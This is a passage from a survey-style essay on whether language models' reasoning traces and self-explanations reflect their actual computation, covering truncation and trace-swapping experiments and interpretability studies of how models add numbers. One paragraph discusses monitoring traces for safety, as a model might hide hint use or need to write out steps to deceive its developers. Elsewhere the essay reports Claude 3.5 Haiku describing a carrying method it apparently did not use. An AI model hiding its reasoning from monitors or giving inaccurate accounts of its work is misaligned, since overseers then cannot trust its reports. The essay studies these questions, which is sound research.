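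The third model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, was misled much less often. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mistakes led it to a wrong answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The automatic scoring probably overstates these rates. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers to these tasks, they found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic scoring.

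Commercial models also differ in how much a mistake in their written steps lowers their accuracy. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) had models follow a fixed series of written steps when retrieved documents might contradict what they already knew. Inserting a mistake into the steps reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative fall of 64%. For three Claude models, the relative change ranged from a 3% rise to a 7% fall, even though using the written steps had made them more accurate on misleading documents. The steps may have helped Claude for reasons unrelated to their content, or Claude may have detected the mistakes.

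### When does the answer settle?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, repeated the truncation test on three newer reasoning models. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They kept only traces that had made a large difference. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, where the rise was a median of 4.6 times as large as at any other sentence. The jump came 43–68% of the way through the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, but only 13–23% of the way through for Gemma 4.

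Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer the same in 61% of runs, and changing 20% of those after it did so in 95%. They conclude that the later text, which often includes phrases about rechecking, has little or no influence on the answer.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the original derivation was still in the model's context. Checks that overturn an answer will also tend to come before the answer settles, so most checks after that point found nothing wrong, but they can still be real checks.

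*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, gives more reason to think that some of these phrases reflect real changes in the answer a model favours. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where probes found a large shift in that answer. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' result, since one response can contain a real shift followed by unnecessary rechecking.

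The two groups disagree more about what makes a trace unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues could cut up to 80% of tokens by stopping early on MMLU's easier recall questions, but only 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues found that a model's family mattered more than difficulty.

### Training on traces from other problems

These tests change a trace after training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead used the wrong traces during training. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned from traces of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A third group learned from correct solutions paired with A* traces from other mazes.

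The models trained on swapped traces solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 10.0% for models trained without traces. They solved the mazes even though every trace they wrote was wrong. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore irrelevant traces only when all of them are irrelevant.

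This shows that a model can benefit from training on traces without using what they describe. The model trained on correct traces may still use what they describe, because the two models could solve the same mazes by different methods, just as Cummins's machines do when they multiply.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on artificial word problems whose traces a program can check step by step. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on written descriptions of maze searches. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training.

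| Model and test | No trace (%) | Trace from another problem (%) | Correct trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar mazes | 10.0 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| Small model, word problems with 15 operations | 24.7 | 19.9 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |

Unrelated traces helped only in the first row. In the long word problems, they were slightly worse than no trace, while correct traces helped enormously. Training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original Qwen model's 1.3%, which Valmeekam and colleagues see as preliminary evidence that their findings extend to pretrained models. But training on solutions alone improved on it just as much, so the swapped traces themselves contributed nothing.

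Another reason not to generalise from the small maze models is that they learned a vocabulary of 944 tokens from scratch, whereas large models were trained on many solutions in which the steps do lead to the answer. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to the most advanced ones. These experiments can show that a trace might be irrelevant to a correct answer, but not how often this happens in a large model.

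### Sentences that steer the rest

Some sentences matter because of what they lead the model to write next, and truncating the trace can miss that effect. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its thirteenth sentence, it turned to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. If someone cuts the trace off right after that sentence, the model hasn't done the conversion yet and can't use the result.

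Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. They generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence and 100 that started again just before it, and from the second set they used those in which the new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the answers:

importance = KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)]

As in the circuit experiments, KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 70% of the time with the original sentence and 20% of the time with a different sentence in its place. The importance is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.53.

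By this measure, sentences about planning or backtracking mattered more than calculations. When the model was forced to answer immediately, calculations ranked first. Both rankings can be correct, because a calculation may supply the answer while an earlier plan makes that calculation almost inevitable. The sentence where confidence jumps in a truncation test may therefore not be the one that determined the answer.

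This is good evidence that some sentences do what they describe. The two sets of continuations start from different text, so a consistent difference in their answers must come from that text. In the example, the model also went on to do the conversion. But the main results come from only 20 traces on ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems the model solved 25–75% of the time, where one sentence is more likely to change the outcome than on problems the model always gets right.

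### When the model has to write

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before it writes the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, so the trace must contain something that helps produce the answer. This need not be true when the model can solve the problem without a trace.

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's hint test, defends monitoring traces for safety. They argue that a model can follow an easy hint without writing about it, but that working out how to deceive its developers might take so many steps that it would have to write some of them down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that traces are more informative when a model can't compute the answer without writing.

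Whether a model needs a trace depends on the model as well as the problem, so a newer model may not need a trace that its predecessor needed. On seven of the eight benchmarks in the study by Lanham and colleagues, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the larger models also relied less on their traces, and all the models relied on them less when the sums were easier.

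A model may need a trace to answer correctly even when the trace is not a correct solution. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on word-problem traces after scrambling the tokens in roughly the first 30% of the sentences. On problems with 15 operations, it scored 74.9%, three times the score of a model with no trace, yet none of its traces was valid as a whole. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the remaining sentences were readable.

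The model trained only on correct traces also made mistakes on problems longer than those in its training data. On problems with 23 operations, it got 58.0% right, compared with 17.7% for the model with no trace, so it clearly needed to write a trace. Yet 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. Some of these answers were probably lucky, since always answering zero would score about 15%. Just over half of the invalid traces had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, and a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the steps with the original problem.

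### Do labels such as "planning" and "checking" predict success?

Some researchers sort the steps of a trace into cognitive categories, much as Sternberg divided analogical reasoning into encoding, inference and mapping. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each sentence with one of eight functions, including planning, recalling facts, calculating and checking. But a language model labelling a sentence such as "Let me verify this" can only identify what the sentence appears to do.

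Such labels can depend heavily on the instructions given to the labeller. Jia and Mu had a language model label traces that recovered from an inserted mistake as either ignoring or correcting it. The share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. People can apply the categories more consistently, since two annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample that also included traces with wrong answers.

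Behaviour that looks like planning may also come from how researchers set the problems. An earlier study found that models trained on the artificial word problems calculated only the quantities they needed, and interpreted this as planning. Puduppully and colleagues noticed that every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain. When they asked for an earlier one, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the last quantity. They conclude that the short solutions reflect how the questions are posed. However, over 90% of the correct solutions still contained no unnecessary steps, so the models adapted to the new question most of the time.

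The labels are somewhat related to success. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared traces from models with records of people's reasoning. After adjusting for length, correct traces contained more labelled elements than incorrect ones. Largely the same elements predicted success in both groups, including breaking a problem into parts and reasoning forward from known facts. The labels predicted success better for people, whose reasoning became much less coherent when they were wrong, than for models, whose traces were almost as coherent when they failed.

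But adjusting for length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that generating hypotheses and organising information both took up a larger share of the trace when the mathematics problem was harder, and also when the trace was longer. It responds that the position and context of these processes matter more than their presence. That may be true, but position could also vary with difficulty.

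Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and checking makes up 10% of its traces on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each and traces of equal length, checking will make up 15% of the correct traces and 27.5% of the incorrect ones, even if it never affects an answer. Difficulty alone could also explain why people in *Cognitive Foundations* devoted 17% of their reasoning to monitoring and controlling their own thinking when they were right and 25% when they were wrong.

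A better test would compare many attempts by one model at the same problem, so that difficulty stays constant, and match the attempts for length. If checking were still more common in the correct attempts, the label would help predict correctness even after accounting for difficulty and length. Researchers could then use Bogdan and colleagues' method to replace the checking sentences and see whether the model made more mistakes.

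## What do the three kinds of account say about how a model adds two numbers?

Children learn to add numbers from the right. For 36 + 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Addition is a good behaviour for comparing the three kinds of account because researchers know its structure exactly, including the correct carry in every column. Knowing this, they may also be tempted to credit a model with the school method when it does something else.

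### Which sums are hard?

If a model used the school method, we would expect more mistakes on longer sums, which have more columns, and on sums with more carries. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Accuracy did fall as the numbers got longer, to well below 100%, and most models made some mistakes even at 20 digits. A version of Gemini that could run code did much better, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

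The number of carries predicts accuracy less well. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relationship between the two. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five kinds of sum, with 100 sums of each kind.

| Example | Carries | Tens digits add up to | Mistral correct (%) | Gemma correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 0 | 5 | 99 | 100 |
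| 236 + 125 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 99 |
| 252 + 163 | 1 | 11 | 100 | 98 |
| 256 + 142 | 0 | 9 | 71 | 86 |
| 246 + 155 | 2 | 9 | 77 | 80 |

256 + 142 was harder for the models than 252 + 163, even though it has no carry. They write the answer from left to right, so they have to choose the hundreds digit first. Baeumel and colleagues propose that they look only one column ahead. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there can't be a carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there must be one. If they add up to 9, as in 256 + 142, the carry depends on the units, and the model has to guess.

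This rule also correctly predicted a weakness in Llama-3, which writes three digits as a single token and got at least 99% of all five kinds right. In six-digit sums, Llama-3 has to write the first three digits before the last three, so it should make more errors when the hundreds digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the tens. Its accuracy on the affected digit dropped sharply in those sums.

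The rule locates the hard sums better than it predicts how often models get them wrong. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to what the models achieved, but they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10% of pairs add up to 9, so guessing on those would give 95% accuracy. Gemma got 97–98%. Both models got well over half of the hard sums right, whether or not there was a carry, so they must have some information about the units.

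### Do the mistakes show that a model carries?

Bie and colleagues found two common mistakes. In one, the model's answer begins as though one number had been shifted a few places left or right. In the other, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together these account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

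The carrying mistakes look roughly independent of each other. If a model makes a carrying mistake in 2% of the columns that add up to 9 or 10, it will add 15 such columns without one about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which no one could have predicted from the school method. It reads digits in groups of three, and shorter groups seem to cause trouble.

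It is natural to call the second kind of mistake a failure to carry, but a system that never carries could make it too. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate a continuous quantity and round it down. If the columns to the right of a digit add up to s₁, s₂ and so on, this quantity is:

Φ = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + …

The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 256 + 142, Φ is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so a small overestimate would produce a false carry. For 252 + 163, Φ is 1.15, so a small error is less likely to change the carry.

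Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were most common when Φ was close to a whole number. A curve with one adjustable noise level fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80, and the fitted noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, an estimate of 0.98 would land on the wrong side of 1 about 34% of the time, and an estimate of 1.15 about 0.1% of the time.

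Φ comes from the question, so the impressive fit describes which sums are hard. It would make an excellent task baseline, but it doesn't show that Qwen computes Φ. Wen and colleagues also have some evidence from inside the model. A probe read the correct carry from the last layer with 96.8% accuracy, and pushing the activations from the typical pattern for one digit towards that for the next changed the output digit. Smaller pushes were enough when the model had already made a mistake near a threshold. But the last layer's activations are converted directly into the output, so a push from "4" towards "5" should work however the model arrived at 4, and a smaller push should be enough when the two digits are nearly tied.

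### What have researchers found inside models?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used the method from *Circuit Tracing* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement model, which approximates the original feed-forward blocks with parts that are easier to interpret, and followed the connections between its features. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" leading to "about 92". The other works out the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to "ends in 5".

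Combining the rough estimate with the last digit doesn't require a carry. If the estimate narrows the answer to 88–97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. We might not be able to distinguish this method from the school method by its mistakes, because an estimate that is ten too low gives 85, and so does forgetting the carry in the school method.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text outside arithmetic exercises. When Haiku completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to produce the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This result comes from a single example.

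Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate the activations for a number *a* with a straight line and four circles, which together form a kind of helix:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C converts these nine values into activations. On the circle with T = 10, 36 and 6 share a position because they have the same last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by moving around these circles as a hand moves around a clock. To add 59 to 36, moving nine places from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 95, while the line and the largest circle represent the sum's size.

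To test the helix in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the researchers ran the model on one sum and inserted activations for the first number of another sum. The original activations raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Those rebuilt from the nine largest principal components raised it by 6.13, and those from a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

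The evidence for the clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for *a* and *b* going into the middle layers and a helix for *a* + *b* coming out, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines them. Any successful method has to end up with some representation of the answer, so the helix for *a* + *b* is only weak evidence that the model uses the clock. They also chose T = 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten, so some of the structure came from the task.

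In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual units of the feed-forward blocks, called neurons, mostly in Llama3-8B. They found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance by their measure, then narrowed it down to 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it helps the model answer 226 − 68. Each neuron contributes only a little, but together they usually give the right number the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

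The researchers could assign 91% of the neurons to a type of heuristic, such as "the first number is even". When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less, so the damage was selective, as the intervention test requires.

Their account explained mistakes less well. They thought the model might fail on problems with too few relevant heuristics, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong, but that is close to saying that the correct answer scored lower.

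### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe similar findings. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is periodic, with a period of 10, and could get its input from the helix. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes information about size, as one of Haiku's two paths does. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so different models can't fully explain their different conclusions.

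The two teams disagree about whether models add with a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a larger collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark say all three models they studied use the clock method, but accept that it may be one of several. The helix for *a* + *b* also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. Finding the step that combines the two numbers would do more to settle this than finding more periodic neurons.

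None of these accounts includes an explicit carry, although networks can learn one. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that represents the carry explicitly. According to the paper, this does not contradict the heuristics in large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

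### Can anyone change the carry?

Researchers can change single digits of the answer in larger models. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, report separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and interventions that alter one digit at a time. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that by about halfway through Llama-3-8B, the activations at the last token of the prompt control the answer. Editing them could change the answer from 423 to 453. An edit learned from answers with one hundreds digit failed on answers with a different hundreds digit unless Yan first rotated the edit in a particular way. Random rotations didn't help.

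Editing the digits of a finished answer shows where the answer is stored, but not how the model computed it. If a model carries, changing the units from 6 + 3 to 6 + 9 should also raise the answer's tens digit by one.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested the carry directly in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. Probes could read both the carry into each column and the carry out of it. Dalton then took 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of the activations to swap, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the final version and 1.6% in the earliest. Replacing all the activations at one layer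 for the eight tokens before the calculation never produced the predicted answer.

This is a clear case of a probe finding information that researchers can't show the model uses. The model may still have a carry, since Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places or the carry may be spread over many places.

### An explanation afterwards and a trace beforehand

When researchers at Anthropic asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Yet they found the same features for rough size and last digit on this prompt too.

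Haiku's training data contain many descriptions of addition by people who learned it at school, so Haiku can produce one without any access to its own calculation. Its answer was a good explanation of how to add, but it restated the task instead of explaining how Haiku had just added the numbers.

A trace written before the answer is different, because the model can use a carry it has written down. Dalton compared Olmo's accuracy with and without written working. Writing out the working raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but neither earlier version gained significantly. The comparison left out sums on which the model never finished its response, and the final version's gain was not significantly larger than the earliest version's. The final version's working also helped the earlier versions more than their own working did, so part of the improvement came from the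 text itself.

Dalton then blocked the model's attention to parts of the working. Hiding a line that used a carry, such as "The hundreds place is 2 + 4 + 1", did little more damage than hiding a random line. The model had calculated the carry in the previous line and could presumably still get it from there. Hiding both lines made the final version change the digit in that column significantly more often than hiding two random lines did. Other digits also changed, so the damage was not limited to the carry. But this is better evidence of carrying than anything researchers have found in the model's activations, and it concerns written working, which Haiku's one-word answer didn't have.

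### How do the accounts score?

The table shows how each account does on the five tests. "Yes" means the published evidence supports the account on that test, "partly" means the evidence is limited or mixed, and "no" means the evidence contradicts the account or can't support it.

| Account | Contrast | Intervention | New prediction | Rivals | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method, inferred from mistakes | No | No | No | No | No |
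| Looking one column ahead | Partly | Untested | Yes | No | Partly |
| Noisy estimate of the carry | Untested | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Separate paths for size and last digit | Untested | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Numbers on a helix | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Adding like a clock | Untested | Partly | Untested | No | No |
| Many heuristics | Untested | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
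| Haiku's explanation afterwards | No | No | Untested | No | No |
| Carrying in written working | Untested | Partly | Untested | Partly | Partly |

The helix account scores best partly because its claim is the narrowest. It describes how models represent numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with other ways of summarising the same activations. The account gets only "partly" for new predictions because the helix did worse than principal components on three of the five other tasks they tried, including multiplying by 1.5.

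Fairly simple experiments could change several of these scores. If the model looks one column ahead, 250 + 140 and 256 + 143 should be equally hard, because the tens digits add up to 9 in both. The noisy-estimate account predicts that the second is much harder, since Φ is 0.90 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The heuristics' score for new predictions would become "yes" if their activity predicted individual mistakes better than a baseline that uses Φ.

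Researchers could show decisively that a model uses the school method if changing an internal carry reliably raised the next digit by one and left the others unchanged. To test written working in the same way, they could replace a carried 1 with a 0 and see whether exactly one digit falls. They could also train a language model until they had verified that it carries internally, and then ask it how it adds. If it gave the same explanation as Haiku, the explanation would be true, but it still wouldn't be evidence of how the model adds.
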